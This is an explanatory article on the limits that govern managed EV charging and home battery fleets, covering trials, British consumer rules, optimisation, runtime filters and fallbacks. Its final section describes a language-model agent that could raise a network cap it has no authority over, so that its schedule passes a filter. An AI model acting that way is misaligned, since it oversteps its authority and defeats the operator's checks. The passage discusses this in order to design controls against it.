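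Many customers do not set the limits they are supposed to set. Ramakrishnan and four colleagues at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, studied 58 drivers in Washington State for EnergyHub, which sells charging software. In *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), they report that only 14% of drivers enter a departure time in the carmaker's app, and that drivers rarely update it. EnergyHub therefore estimates each departure time from when the driver unplugged in the past. Compared with relying on the app, this avoided a missed charge target in 11% of sessions. Because EnergyHub sets the deadline instead of the driver, it has to answer for a wrong estimate.

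A more cautious guess about when a car will be plugged in is wrong less often but gives the optimiser less freedom. The controller in *Predictive Control of EV Overnight Charging with Multi-Session Flexibility* (2025) assumes that drivers plug in around 18:00 and leave around 09:00, each with a standard deviation of one hour. It plans for a plug-in at 20:03 and a departure at 06:57, which leaves 10 hours 54 minutes for charging instead of 15 hours. Only 2% of arrivals are later and 2% of departures earlier. If the two are independent, at least one falls outside the planned window about one night in 25. Allowing 10% at each end would give the optimiser more freedom, but at least one would then fall outside the window about one night in five.

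Network operators limit how much power a group of homes can import or export together. Vaidya and colleagues distinguish fixed limits, such as how much power a cable can carry without overheating, from limits that the operator updates in real time. A street might have an import cap of 40 kW at 18:00, when people are cooking, and 90 kW at 02:00. Caps that vary need an expiry time and a default. If the 18:00 value fails to arrive, the optimiser should use the lowest cap for that street rather than the last one it received.

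In EnergyHub's trial, the software had to keep charging within caps at three levels at once: 20 kW for some groups of four or five cars, 50 kW for a group of 23 and 100 kW for all 58. Some chargers could draw 12 kW, so two cars could exceed a 20 kW cap. The highest combined load of the 58 cars was 85 kW, compared with 127 kW when drivers charged as they liked. The groups were hypothetical because the drivers did not share real transformers. The caps also stayed fixed, so the trial did not test what happens when a network operator changes one at short notice.

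The remaining limits protect the aggregator from its own trading. If its batteries are rated at 100 MW, a volume limit might stop it selling more than 60 MW of their output in any half-hour, so that it can still deliver if some of them fail. A loss limit might stop new sales once the day's losses reach £25,000. It should not stop the delivery of power already sold, because the aggregator would then owe imbalance charges on top of its losses. Limits on individual bids depend on market rules as well as how much risk the aggregator will accept.

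### Consent, settings and overrides under British rules

Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026) covers the customer's part in setting limits. It explains the consumer conditions of the coming load control licence and was published in August with input from the charities Citizens Advice and the Centre for Sustainable Energy. Ofgem uses "must" for what flexibility service providers have to do and "should" for what it strongly encourages them to do.

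A provider must get the customer's explicit permission to control a device. It must explain, at sign-up and throughout the service, how far its control extends and what this means in practice. It must also give customers enough information to avoid signing up the same device with two providers by mistake. Double enrolment would be a technical problem as well as a contractual one, since two optimisers could send one battery opposite setpoints.

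Most of the rules on settings are also "musts". The provider must help customers who need to change their preferences after signing up, and quickly enough to avoid material harm, for example when somebody falls ill and needs a warmer house. It "should", but does not have to, make the settings simple to use and adapt them for people who cannot use an app.

Ofgem's guidance says that providers should offer customers an override, tell them about it, and make sure they can rely on it if load control malfunctions or disrupts essential use. The law is stricter for car chargers. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require a charger to let its owner override demand side response, the adjustment of charging to suit the grid. A driver therefore has a legal right to an override at the charger, while the guidance only encourages a provider to offer one for a heat pump.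 The charger must still refuse an override that could endanger someone.

Under the same regulations, a new charger comes with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. The owner can accept, change or remove them on first use. Other limits could follow this simple model, with the company supplying a sensible default that the customer sees before it takes effect.

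Before selling a service, a provider must collect enough information to judge whether the customer can take part and benefit. If the service controls heating, the provider must also take reasonable steps to flag risks and check suitability before sign-up. Ofgem suggests asking whether the building holds heat, whether the household already underheats it, whether anyone has a medical need for warmth and whether an override would cost the customer money. The answers affect which temperature limits are suitable. A band of 20 to 24 °C may suit a well-insulated house but be unsafe for a frail resident in a draughty one.

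Ofgem's illustrations also show how little some customers might gain. A customer in a small electrically heated flat with a £50 monthly bill saves £1 a month by accepting changes to the heating one day a week, and £3 by accepting them most or all of the time. According to the sample notice for a car, the driver needs to plug in for at least six hours a day to achieve the projected savings. In its *response to Ofgem's consultation on the implementation of the load control licence*, Citizens Advice argues that some of the rules should focus more on outcomes. Under such a rule, a provider would have to show both that it had offered customers a temperature setting and that their homes had stayed warm.

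### The optimisation problem

All these limits, and the prices that compete with them, end up in one mathematical problem. For each device *i* and each interval *t*, the optimiser chooses a charging power cᵢₜ and a discharging power dᵢₜ. It also chooses uᵢ, the energy by which it will miss the customer's target. It looks for the values that minimise the total cost:

Σᵢ Σₜ [ pₜ(cᵢₜ − dᵢₜ)Δ + w dᵢₜ Δ ] + Σᵢ π uᵢ

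The part in square brackets is the cost of energy, less income from energy sold, plus battery wear. The last part is the penalty for missed targets. The solution has to satisfy these conditions:

- Energy balance: eᵢₜ = eᵢₜ₋₁ + η cᵢₜ Δ − dᵢₜ Δ / η
- Charge range: Lᵢ ≤ eᵢₜ ≤ Hᵢ
- Power bounds: 0 ≤ cᵢₜ ≤ Cᵢₜ and 0 ≤ dᵢₜ ≤ Dᵢₜ
- Network caps: −Xₜ ≤ Σᵢ (cᵢₜ − dᵢₜ) ≤ Mₜ, with the sum taken over the devices on one street
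- Customer's target: eᵢ(τᵢ) + uᵢ ≥ Rᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| pₜ | Price of electricity, £ per kWh | Forecast or market |
| Δ | Length of an interval in hours, 1/12 for five minutes | Aggregator's engineers |
| w | Cost of wear, £ per kWh discharged | Commercial director |
| π | Penalty, £ per kWh missing at the deadline | Customer director |
| cᵢₜ, dᵢₜ | Charging and discharging power, kW | Optimiser |
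| uᵢ | Energy missing at the deadline, kWh | Optimiser |
| eᵢₜ | Energy stored at the end of interval *t*, kWh | Latest reading, then the energy balance |
| η | Share of energy kept when charging or discharging, such as 0.95 | Device maker or tests |
| Lᵢ, Hᵢ | Lowest and highest permitted stored energy, kWh | Device maker; the customer's reserve raises Lᵢ |
| Cᵢₜ, Dᵢₜ | Highest charging and discharging power, kW; zero when a car is unplugged | Device maker and plug-in data |
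| Mₜ, Xₜ | Highest import and export for the street's devices, kW | Network operator |
| Rᵢ, τᵢ | Energy the customer needs, kWh, and the deadline | Customer |

For simplicity, this version uses one price for buying and selling electricity, though households usually pay more per unit than they receive. It covers only batteries and cars. A heat pump needs a similar equation, with the temperature of the house in place of stored energy and an extra term for heat that leaks outdoors.

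The wear cost, w, affects when a battery discharges. Suppose power costs 15p per kWh overnight. With 5% lost in each direction, the battery has to draw 1.11 kWh to deliver 1 kWh, which costs 16.6p. If the commercial director sets w at 10p, the optimiser will discharge the battery only when the price is above 26.6p. If w is zero, it will discharge the battery at 17p and use up the warranty for a profit of less than a penny per kWh.

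Leaving out a limit can also lead the optimiser to waste energy. The conditions above don't stop a battery from charging and discharging at the same time. When the price of electricity is negative, consumers are paid to use it, so the optimiser could earn money from the energy lost in the process. Engineers prevent this with another hard limit that stops the battery from doing both in the same interval.

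### Hard limits, soft limits and shadow prices

If no plan can meet every hard limit, the optimiser returns no plan. When the software solves for the whole fleet at once, one impossible driver request can leave 60,000 devices without instructions. Engineers avoid this by making a limit soft if circumstances can make it impossible to meet. A car may not have enough time to charge, so its target allows for the shortfall uᵢ. The network cap stays hard because the cable's capacity is fixed, however urgent a driver's request is.

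A limit is binding if it stops the optimiser from finding a cheaper plan. Its shadow price is the saving in total cost from relaxing it by one unit. Suppose a street reaches its import cap in the half-hour from 02:00, when power costs 10p per kWh, and some cars have to charge later at 18p. One more kilowatt of capacity would move 0.5 kWh to the cheaper period and save 4p, so the cap's shadow price is 4p per kW for that half-hour. If this happens in four half-hours every night, the cap costs £58 per kW a year. The network operator can compare that figure with the cost of a larger transformer.

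Shadow prices help reviewers see which limits are under commercial pressure. A high shadow price on the backup reserve means that the aggregator would earn more by lowering the reserve. A sudden jump may mean that somebody has entered the wrong value. But a shadow price measures only how much slightly relaxing the limit would improve the optimiser's objective, not the harm that the limit prevents. A limit with a shadow price of zero made no difference to this plan, but removing it may still be unsafe. Problems with on/off choices, such as those that enforce the rule against charging and discharging together, do not produce ordinary shadow prices, so engineers usually fix those choices and solve the problem again to obtain shadow prices.

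### Two cars without enough charge

A driver's car needs 20 kWh by 07:00. The penalty π is £0.50 for each kWh not delivered, and during a price spike power costs £1.00 per kWh all night. Ignoring losses, delivering the full 20 kWh would cost £20, while delivering none would incur a £10 penalty. The optimiser correctly calculates that not charging is cheaper, so it does not charge the car.

Whoever set the penalty at £0.50 per kWh decided, perhaps without realising it, that the driver should go without the energy whenever power costs more than that. They may have overlooked this particularly if prices had never been so high. The shadow price of the driver's target would reveal the choice. It normally equals the cost of charging one more kWh, but on this night it is exactly £0.50, the same as the penalty, because the optimiser is leaving the target unmet instead of buying more energy. An alarm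 set to go off when the shadow price reaches the penalty would warn staff before the driver wakes up.

The table gives the penalty to the customer director because it determines how strong a promise to customers is, even though it appears in the objective, which the example aggregator's commercial director owns. The value could reflect the driver's loss from a missing kWh, such as the price of public rapid charging and the time spent waiting for it. The customer director might also set the penalty at £5 per kWh for the first 8 kWh, enough for a short trip, and £0.80 per kWh for the rest. In the price spike, the optimiser would then charge 8 kWh and leave the other 12.

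On another night, the driver plugs in at 05:00 and still asks for 20 kWh by 07:00. The charger delivers at most 7 kW, so the car can take only 14 kWh in two hours. No penalty can supply the missing 6 kWh. If the target is hard, the optimiser finds no schedule. If it is soft, the result depends on the electricity price. With a £0.50 penalty, the car gets 14 kWh on a cheap night and nothing during the price spike.

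The aggregator needs a rule for this case before it happens. One reasonable rule is to start charging at once at full power, whatever the price, and keep the car out of any market commitment. The aggregator would also send the driver a message at 05:00 saying that the car will have 14 of the 20 kWh by 07:00 and the rest by 07:51. The early message wouldn't change how much energy the car gets, but it would let the driver plan a stop or a later departure.

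Such requests are uncommon, but they do occur. In the Norwegian home-charging records used in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, the average session lasts 12 hours 16 minutes, with a standard deviation of 11 hours 12 minutes. The length of a single driver's sessions varies nearly as much. The chargers in those records deliver at most 3.7 kW, so 20 kWh would take at least 5.4 hours.

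### How often customers override the software

Trials have found few overrides, but only among people who had agreed to take part. *AI in Charge*, by Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026), describes one of the largest trials, on a British tariff that schedules car charging automatically. It found few overrides over more than a year, and similar override behaviour in the United States, Germany and Spain. Evison (2025), in *AI-managed EV charging 'could save £650' on bills*, reports that over half the households never overrode the software, which optimised 97.7% of the electricity used, and that 85% of those who switched to the tariff stayed for the 12 months. Simpson, Metcalfe and Schein (2024), in *Price Sensitivity and the Welfare Impacts of Managed Charging*, registered what appears to be the same trial, with a plan to offer 13,233 customers money to switch. Only those who switched could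 override the software, so the number who could do so was smaller.

The 58 drivers in EnergyHub's trial overrode an average of 2.3 charging sessions a month, despite receiving $10 for each month with no more than three overrides. Many did not know they had overridden any. Some had set a schedule in the car or charger that conflicted with EnergyHub's instructions, and the system counted the conflict as an opt-out. An aggregator would therefore be wrong to treat every override in this data as a deliberate choice.

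A technical fault can also be mistaken for customers' choices. NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) covers a summer trial with 33,060 participants, run with the supplier OVO and the charging company Ohme. In late August, the number of OVO customers leaving the trial rose. Investigators found that a system fault had wrongly removed 725 people, who then missed the payments for the final month. NESO reports that 80% of the 6,923 participants who answered a separate survey described a favourable experience, but about two-thirds of the people who received the survey did not reply.

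The strongest evidence that many drivers want to keep control comes from people who never joined a managed charging programme. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) randomly assigned 12,174 Californian households with electric cars to different offers. Only 1.0% of those offered managed charging without payment enrolled, and 4.6% of those offered $40 a month. Across all payment levels, 124 households joined. They could choose between managed and unmanaged charging each time they plugged in, and about a fifth of them never used managed charging. Only five households left. Burlig and colleagues suggest that people may dislike sharing their car's data even when they keep control of it. A low override rate among volunteers is therefore weak evidence of how other customers would react if a supplier made automated control the default.

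There is less evidence on missed promises. In EnergyHub's trial, every car that stayed plugged in for long enough reached its target. That result excludes impossible requests and early departures, when drivers are most likely to complain. The software's vendor also commissioned the study, which had 58 volunteers. None of these trials tested whether automated heat pumps kept homes within the promised temperature range, so the evidence for comfort limits is even weaker.

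### Signing off a change

The example aggregator keeps its limits in a file separate from the optimiser's code. Each entry gives the value, its unit, the devices it covers, the owner and the reason for it. A change creates a new version and keeps the old one. Temporary changes also have an expiry time, so that a cap set for one weekend's roadworks does not stay in force after the work ends.

Suppose the customer director wants to raise the penalty for an uncharged car from £0.50 to £2.00 per kWh. An engineer reruns the optimiser with both values on data from last winter's most expensive week, and reports the cost and the number of cars that would have missed their targets in each case. The customer director approves the change, and a second person checks the unit and the list of devices. The aggregator then applies the new value to 1% of its cars for a few days before extending it to the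 rest.

Customers' own settings cannot and need not go through this process. A customer who raises a backup reserve from 2 kWh to 4 kWh should see the change take effect at the next run. The software only has to check that the value is possible. The aggregator must still record the old and new values and the time of the change, because a dispute about a flat battery may depend on them.

Tightening a limit can be unsafe. If the duty manager raises the reserve of all 20,000 batteries to 4 kWh before a storm, when each holds only 2 kWh, every battery immediately breaches the limit. A battery can gain only 0.4 kWh in five minutes at full power, so no plan can satisfy the new hard limit at the next run. All the batteries would also try to charge together, raising demand by as much as 100 MW. It would be better to require them to reach 4 kWh within two hours, so that the optimiser can spread the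 charging out. The aggregator can let its duty manager tighten limits in this way overnight and allow only the limits' owners to loosen them.

### How limits go wrong

Some of the most damaging mistakes are clerical. If the penalty field is in pence and somebody types 0.50, meaning 50p, the penalty becomes half a penny per kWh and the optimiser will leave cars uncharged on almost every night. Storing units with the numbers and rejecting implausible values would catch that error, but not a ready-by time of 07:00 that the software reads as Greenwich Mean Time. Every car would be ready on time in winter but could be an hour late after the clocks go forward. Only a test that compares the schedule with a driver's real departure time on a summer date would reveal the fault.

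A correct limit also fails if the software applies it to old data. Suppose a battery last reported 7 kWh of stored energy three hours ago and has since run down to 2 kWh. The optimiser plans to discharge 5 kWh and keep a 2 kWh reserve. Its plan satisfies every limit, but the battery is already at its reserve. In EnergyHub's trial, drivers' overrides accounted for about 42% of the sessions in which cars charged during peak hours. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the other 58% to causes unrelated to drivers' needs, such as delayed data and errors. The aggregator therefore needs a limit on the age of a reading. For example, if a reading is more than ten minutes old, the optimiser could assume that the battery is at its reserve and leave it out of new commitments. Checks while the software runs can then block any instruction based on an older reading.

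Commercial pressure loosens limits more gradually. Lowering the reserve from 2 kWh to 1 kWh in 20,000 batteries would free 20 MWh, worth £4,000 on an evening when the aggregator can earn 20p per kWh. Most households wouldn't notice until a power cut. Three small reductions, each with a sensible reason, could leave a reserve that no one would have approved in one step. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each proposed reserve with the level customers originally agreed to, as well as the current one.

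A company can also ask customers openly for more freedom. In the CrowdFlex trial, OVO used messages and payments to encourage some drivers to accept later ready-by times, which were typically around 07:00. Drivers moved their times, but NESO found no significant gain in flexibility beyond what payments for plugging in had achieved, possibly because the changes were too small. These customers knew what they were giving up and could change it back, unlike customers whose reserve is lowered by a software update without clear notice.

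Limits that are each sensible can be impossible to meet together. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested managed charging in Alberta and found that participants tolerated it well. According to *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), the experiment involved 202 car owners and placed cars in groups of ten behind virtual transformers with capacities of 12 to 24 kW. Managed charging halved the breaches of those capacities. If ten cars each need 20 kWh between midnight and 07:00, they need 200 kWh in total, but a 24 kW cap allows only 168 kWh. The cars will be at least 32 kWh short, or at least 116 kWh short with a 12 kW cap.

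The aggregator has to decide in advance which limits to relax when it cannot meet them all. A defensible order of priority is device safety and the network cap first, customers' needs next and trading income last. The optimiser can follow this order by solving the problem in stages. It first finds the smallest total shortfall in customers' needs that the safety and network limits allow, then looks for the cheapest plan with that shortfall. This method never leaves a car uncharged because electricity is expensive, but the aggregator has to pay the market price, however high it is.

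Even then, one or more drivers must bear the 32 kWh shortfall. With a single penalty per kWh, leaving ten cars 3.2 kWh short incurs the same total penalty as leaving one car with nothing and another 12 kWh short. A penalty that rises with each driver's shortfall would spread it more evenly. The aggregator might instead protect drivers who have told it about long journeys or medical appointments. The customer director has to choose between these rules, because otherwise who goes short may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the software lists the cars.

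## Enforcing the limits while the software runs

A limit inside the optimiser applies to the plan, and actual events can differ from the plan. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* simulates a New Zealand home in which a conventional optimiser had to keep the temperature within a comfort band for a year. The temperature was outside the band for 103 hours with accurate forecasts, and for 1,443 hours with typical forecast errors of 1.3 °C for temperature, 18% for solar output and 9% for price. The limits were the same in both cases, and the annual cost differed by no more than NZ$10, so checking only the bills would not have revealed the problem.

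A controller trained by reinforcement learning often has no built-in hard limits. Training lowers its reward when it breaks a limit, which makes breaches rarer but does not rule them out. In the same study, five trained copies of one such controller differed only in their random starting point. One missed the car's charging target every day of the year, and the other four broke the comfort limit.

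A correct setpoint can also arrive too late. If the optimiser sends a battery a command at 17:30 to discharge at 5 kW and the command arrives at 18:10, the battery may already be down to its reserve.

Operators add guardrails, which are separate mechanisms that check instructions while the system runs and block or change those that break a limit. Ofgem's AI guidance gives a general reason for this, which is that the reliability of an AI component is hard to establish, so much of the overall reliability has to come from the system around it.

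### Checking the inputs

The first layer checks the data before the optimiser uses it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller with five such checks. Its forecasting model learns from new readings every five minutes, so a bad reading could damage the model as well as the current plan. The software fills in a missing reading from the same unit's recent pattern at that time of day. It clips temperatures to a plausible range and replaces undefined numbers with zero. It also limits how far any one cycle of readings can change the model, and protects the saved model from interrupted updates.

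A battery fleet needs similar checks. For example, a reading of the energy stored in a 10 kWh battery must be between 0 and 10 kWh, and it must be recent.

Wrong values that look plausible are harder to catch. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* describes a field trial in real houses in which one controller received the car's charge level at a hundredth of its true value. A car at 60% would have appeared to be at 0.6%, which is possible, so a range check would accept it. Comparing the charge level with the charger's meter could reveal the error. After the charger delivers 5 kWh to a 50 kWh battery, the charge level should have risen by about ten percentage points, but the faulty reading would show a rise of only a tenth of a point.

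### Replacing a forbidden setpoint with a permitted one

The second layer is a filter between the optimiser and the devices. It leaves permitted setpoints alone and replaces a forbidden set with the nearest permitted one. For devices that share an import cap, the filter solves this problem:

minimise Σᵢ (pᵢ − aᵢ)², subject to Σᵢ pᵢ ≤ M and 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ Cᵢ

Here aᵢ is the charging power that the optimiser proposes for device *i*, pᵢ is the power that the filter sends, Cᵢ is the device's maximum and M is the cap. Squaring makes each further kilowatt cut from one device count for more than the last, so the cheapest solution spreads the cuts equally. If every proposal is within its device's own maximum, the answer is:

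pᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − λ)

The filter uses λ = 0 if the proposals fit under the cap. Otherwise it raises λ until the total equals M.

Suppose the proposed charging rates for three batteries on one street are 5, 5 and 2 kW, and their combined cap is 9 kW. The total is 12 kW, so the filter has to remove 3 kW. It cuts each rate by 1 kW, to 4, 4 and 1 kW. An engineer might instead multiply every proposed rate by 9/12, which gives 3.75, 3.75 and 1.5 kW.

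"Nearest" can also mean the fewest changes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses this definition in a filter that prevents power lines from overloading. Applied to the three batteries, it would cut one of the larger ones to 2 kW and leave the other two unchanged.

| Rule | Power sent, kW | Share of its request that each battery loses |
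|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | 4, 4, 1 | 20%, 20%, 50% |
| Proportional scaling | 3.75, 3.75, 1.5 | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Fewest changes | 2, 5, 2 | 60%, 0%, 0% |

All three results are safe for the cable, but they treat the households differently. Under the nearest-point rule, the household with the smallest request loses half of it. If the cap fell to 5 kW, that household would get nothing and the other two would get 2.5 kW each. An engineer may choose squared distance because it is easy to compute, without noticing that the choice also determines how much each household gets. In the example aggregator, the customer director should be responsible for this choice and the other rules for sharing a shortage.

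The director can express the choice as weights. If the filter minimises Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − aᵢ)² and sets each weight wᵢ to 1/aᵢ, it reproduces proportional scaling. A higher weight protects a household that, for example, needs its battery for medical equipment. The weights can go in the same file as the predefined limits.

Some limits depend on more than the current interval. A car that needs 20 kWh by 07:00 can still be waiting at 03:00 without breaking a limit, but with a 7 kW charger it must start by 04:09 and then charge at full power. At every step, the guard in the New Zealand study calculates the lowest charge level from which the car can still reach its target, and raises the charging power if the car would otherwise be below that level at the next step. This leaves the optimiser as much freedom as possible, but a car that starts at the last moment will miss its target if the driver leaves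 early.

A filter can also check a whole schedule. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) simulates the battery's stored energy over the full schedule and corrects it only if a step would break a limit. The correction keeps each decision to charge or discharge and changes only the amount of power.

### Four simulated tests of filters

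Four studies from 2026 each simulated a learned controller with and without a filter. The New Zealand study covered one home over a year. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, simulated a 2.5 MW battery trading at New York prices. Their safeguards were a mask that removes forbidden options before the controller chooses and a projection that corrects any forbidden choice afterwards.

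*HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) tested a voltage filter on five versions of an Australian local network with 200 to 3,218 electric cars. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulated the heating of one Swiss bedroom, using a model trained on data from a real building. The controller had to keep its energy use within a budget when a system operator asked for flexibility.

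| Study | Without the filter | With the filter | Cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand home | Car below target on 122 days; 877 hours outside the comfort band | 0 days; 104 hours | Annual cost 8% higher |
| Chen and colleagues | 23 breaches of the limit on how fast power may change | None | None: profit per two weeks rose from $14.31 to $18.04 |
| Wang and colleagues | Voltage out of range in 3.9–7.7% of hourly checks | 0.5–3.4% | Lower reward, from delayed charging and extra discharging |
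| Jüni and colleagues | Some flexibility requests missed | All met | Monthly cost 7% higher, slightly more discomfort |

In the New Zealand home, the filter could not prevent every hour of discomfort because it could not make the heat pump exceed its maximum power. The result also somewhat overstates the filter's performance, since the filter predicted the temperature with the same equation that simulated the house, and a real house would not match its model so closely. When the filter was added only after training, the temperature was outside the band for 196 hours, nearly twice as many as when the controller was trained with the filter in place.

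Chen and colleagues recorded both the controller's proposed actions and the battery's executed ones. Without the mask, the controller proposed a forbidden action in about a third of its hourly decisions, and the projection corrected every one. A log of executed actions alone would not have shown these proposals. The figures in the table are for April to June 2020, when a conventional optimiser that counted the cost of wear earned $22.94 per two weeks, more than the learned controller.

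The filter tested by Wang and colleagues reduced voltage problems without eliminating them. It relies on an approximate model of the network and stops after ten rounds of corrections, even if some voltages are still out of range. A later rule, which makes sure that cars are ready to leave, can also reverse a correction, so the order of the layers determines which limit takes priority. At least 99% of cars in these tests counted as ready when they left, but the study allowed them to be up to ten percentage points below their target charge.

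On one representative day with 3,218 cars, the filter acted in 9 of the 24 hours and changed the setpoints of up to 98% of the cars at once. Whoever runs such a system is as accountable for the filter's actions as for the controller's.

Jüni and colleagues' filter is much simpler. It divides the energy left in the budget by the time left in the event to get an average power, for example 1.5 kW when 6 kWh is left for four hours. The filter lets the controller exceed this average by a tolerance that shrinks towards the end of the event. It needs no model of the building because it enforces an energy budget rather than a temperature.

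### What a filter's guarantee depends on

A proof that a filter will always keep the system within a limit holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, lists three practical needs: fresh measurements with justified error bounds, a feasible corrective action, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

Engineers can allow for a known measurement error by tightening the limit. If the reading of a street's load can be 0.5 kW too low, a filter that enforces a limit of 8.5 kW will keep the true load under 9 kW. They can't allow for an error that nobody has considered. In the field trial in real houses, the safety layer counted only active power, the part that does useful work, which amounts to assuming a power factor of 1. At a power factor of 0.9, a 9 kW load puts the same current through a cable as a 10 kW load at a power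 factor of 1.

The trial also had more basic problems. It ran from April to June 2024 and produced 48 usable days. The researchers discarded another 19 because of missing data, circuit-breaker trips or batteries that had not reached full charge when the controllers switched over. One battery did not respond to instructions for two days until somebody intervened, and another stopped responding when full, so the filter could not enforce limits through them during those periods.

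Other field evidence is also limited. Ali and colleagues ran their learned cooling controller on 104 hotel units, but only in shadow mode, where the software logs its commands without carrying them out. This test can show whether the commands look sensible, but not whether the guardrails keep guests comfortable.

A company can check a filter without inspecting the controller behind it. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that network operators may be unable to verify every controller on thousands of small devices, and that makers may refuse to disclose their algorithms. Operators could instead verify a common filter. Researchers do not yet know how little information the network operator and aggregator can exchange while keeping the filter safe.

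The alternative is to certify the controller itself after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated house. It calculates a bound on how sharply the controller's output can change with its inputs, and uses the bound to prove that the controller meets its constraints with a margin of 2 °C. Such a certificate applies to one trained controller and one building model, so the company would need a new certificate after retraining.

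### Limits and timers inside the device

The third layer is in the device. A battery's firmware can block discharging when the cells are too hot, even if the aggregator has instructed it. This protection needs no internet connection, so it still works when every layer above it has failed.

A device has little information about its neighbours, though. Each of the three batteries on the street can stay within its own 5 kW rating while together they exceed the 9 kW cap. One precaution is to store a smaller limit in each battery for use when it loses contact. At 3 kW each, the three could not exceed 9 kW even without coordination.

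The device switches to such a limit when a loss-of-signal timer runs out. *Physical AI* describes giving each command a "validity lease". Once the lease expires, the machine may not carry out the command unless the software confirms it again. In the example fleet, each setpoint could expire after ten minutes, or two runs of the optimiser.

A shorter lease limits the harm from an old instruction but causes more false alarms. Suppose a device misses 10% of its messages at random. With a ten-minute lease, two consecutive losses trigger the timer, which would happen about 2.6 times a day. With a fifteen-minute lease, it takes three consecutive losses, which would happen about once every four days. Real connection faults tend to last longer than one message, so the aggregator should set the lease from its own records.

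Timers can also cause trouble by expiring together. If the aggregator's service failed just after 17:30, while 20,000 batteries were exporting 60 MW, they would all stop at 17:40. Adding a random delay of up to five minutes to each timer would slow the loss to about 12 MW a minute.

### Fallback schedules

When a lease expires or a filter finds no permitted action, the device needs a fallback schedule, a simple, safe plan that works without the optimiser. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) describes a supervisor that checks each action a learned controller proposes. If an action would charge a car faster than the hardware allows or drain a home battery too far, the supervisor replaces it with one based on rules that put stability and comfort ahead of savings.

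In the example fleet, a battery on fallback could stop exporting, keep its reserve and serve only its own home. A car could charge during fixed night hours, and a heat pump could return to its thermostat. Each device has to store its schedule locally and update it while connected, because a driver may change the ready-by time at 22:00 and the car may lose its connection at 23:00.

The fallback has to meet the same limits as the normal plan. If all 30,000 cars responded to a failure by charging at full power, they would draw 210 MW. Each car therefore needs a different start time or a lower charging power, and engineers need to test the whole fleet on fallback, not just one device.

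The aggregator also needs a rule for returning to normal. The hotel controller designed by Ali and colleagues moves a unit from shadow mode to live control after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, or when an operator approves the change. It automatically returns the unit to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two thresholds stops the system from switching back and forth. These thresholds would be far too lax for a limit that protects a cable.

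Even a good fallback can be impossible to follow. If a street's cap falls below what its homes are using for everything else, stopping every battery and charger will not bring the load under it. The network operator then has to deal with the overload by other means.

### What an emergency stop can do

An emergency stop overrides the optimiser's decisions across all or part of the fleet. It needs to offer more than one option, because stopping a fleet in mid-delivery is itself a disturbance. The next section discusses who should press it.

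| Action | Effect on the fleet | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop making new offers | None at first | The aggregator must still deliver what it has sold |
| Stop the optimiser | Devices follow their last setpoints until these expire | A bad setpoint continues for up to ten minutes |
| Move to fallback in stages | Output falls over several minutes | Some faulty instructions run a little longer |
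| Halt every device at once | Output stops within seconds | The grid suddenly has to replace it |

Suppose the aggregator has sold 60 MW from its fleet from 17:30 to 18:00, and the duty manager halts the fleet at 17:35. The grid loses 60 MW at once, and the aggregator delivers 25 MWh less than it sold. Reducing output steadily to zero over ten minutes would cut the shortfall to 20 MWh and give the system operator time to call on other sources. If the fleet were charging instead, a sudden stop would leave the grid with too much power.

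An immediate halt makes sense if the setpoints could start a fire or overload a cable, but a staged stop does less harm if the optimiser has only used a wrong price. The aggregator can also stop only the affected devices. For example, if 4,000 batteries from one maker malfunction while each is exporting 3 kW, stopping them removes 12 MW and leaves the other 48 MW in place.

A stop command cannot reach a device that has lost its connection, so the timers have to work independently. It also does not cancel a sale or refill a battery that the software has already drained.

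### Agents that write the optimisation problem

The layers described so far are designed for software that works within limits written by people. An agent built on a language model could also write the optimisation problem itself, including the objective and limits, then run a solver and decide what to do if no solution exists. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for controlling such agents in energy systems.

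Their central concern is an agent that loosens a limit to make an impossible problem solvable. In the earlier example of ten cars behind a 24 kW transformer, the cars needed 200 kWh in seven hours, which would take nearly 29 kW. An agent could raise the cap to 29 kW, although the authority to do so belongs to the network operator, and produce a schedule that satisfies every limit in the altered problem. A filter that read its limits from that problem would pass the schedule.

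Existing rules for energy systems authorise individual actions, such as a switching order or a change of setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that people should instead authorise a goal and the bounds within which the agent may pursue it. The table shows how the four parts of their specification apply to the example fleet.

| Part | What people decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem family | Which problems the agent may pose | A 24-hour schedule with the approved objective |
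| Relaxation set | Which limits it may loosen, and by how much | A car's target by up to 4 kWh, but never a network cap |
| Trajectory envelope | The bounds on the whole course of events | Exports up to 60 MW, changing by at most 10 MW per run |
| Commitment quota | How much the agent may promise to others | 60 MW in any half-hour |

A separate veto layer would check the problem before the solver runs, not only the resulting setpoints. The framework also calls for a ledger to stop the agent from promising the same battery capacity to two buyers. The framework would label the source of all information and keep text apart from measurements, so that an emailed request for a higher cap could not pass as an instruction from the network operator. People would approve what the agent's tools can do in combination, rather than a list of tools.

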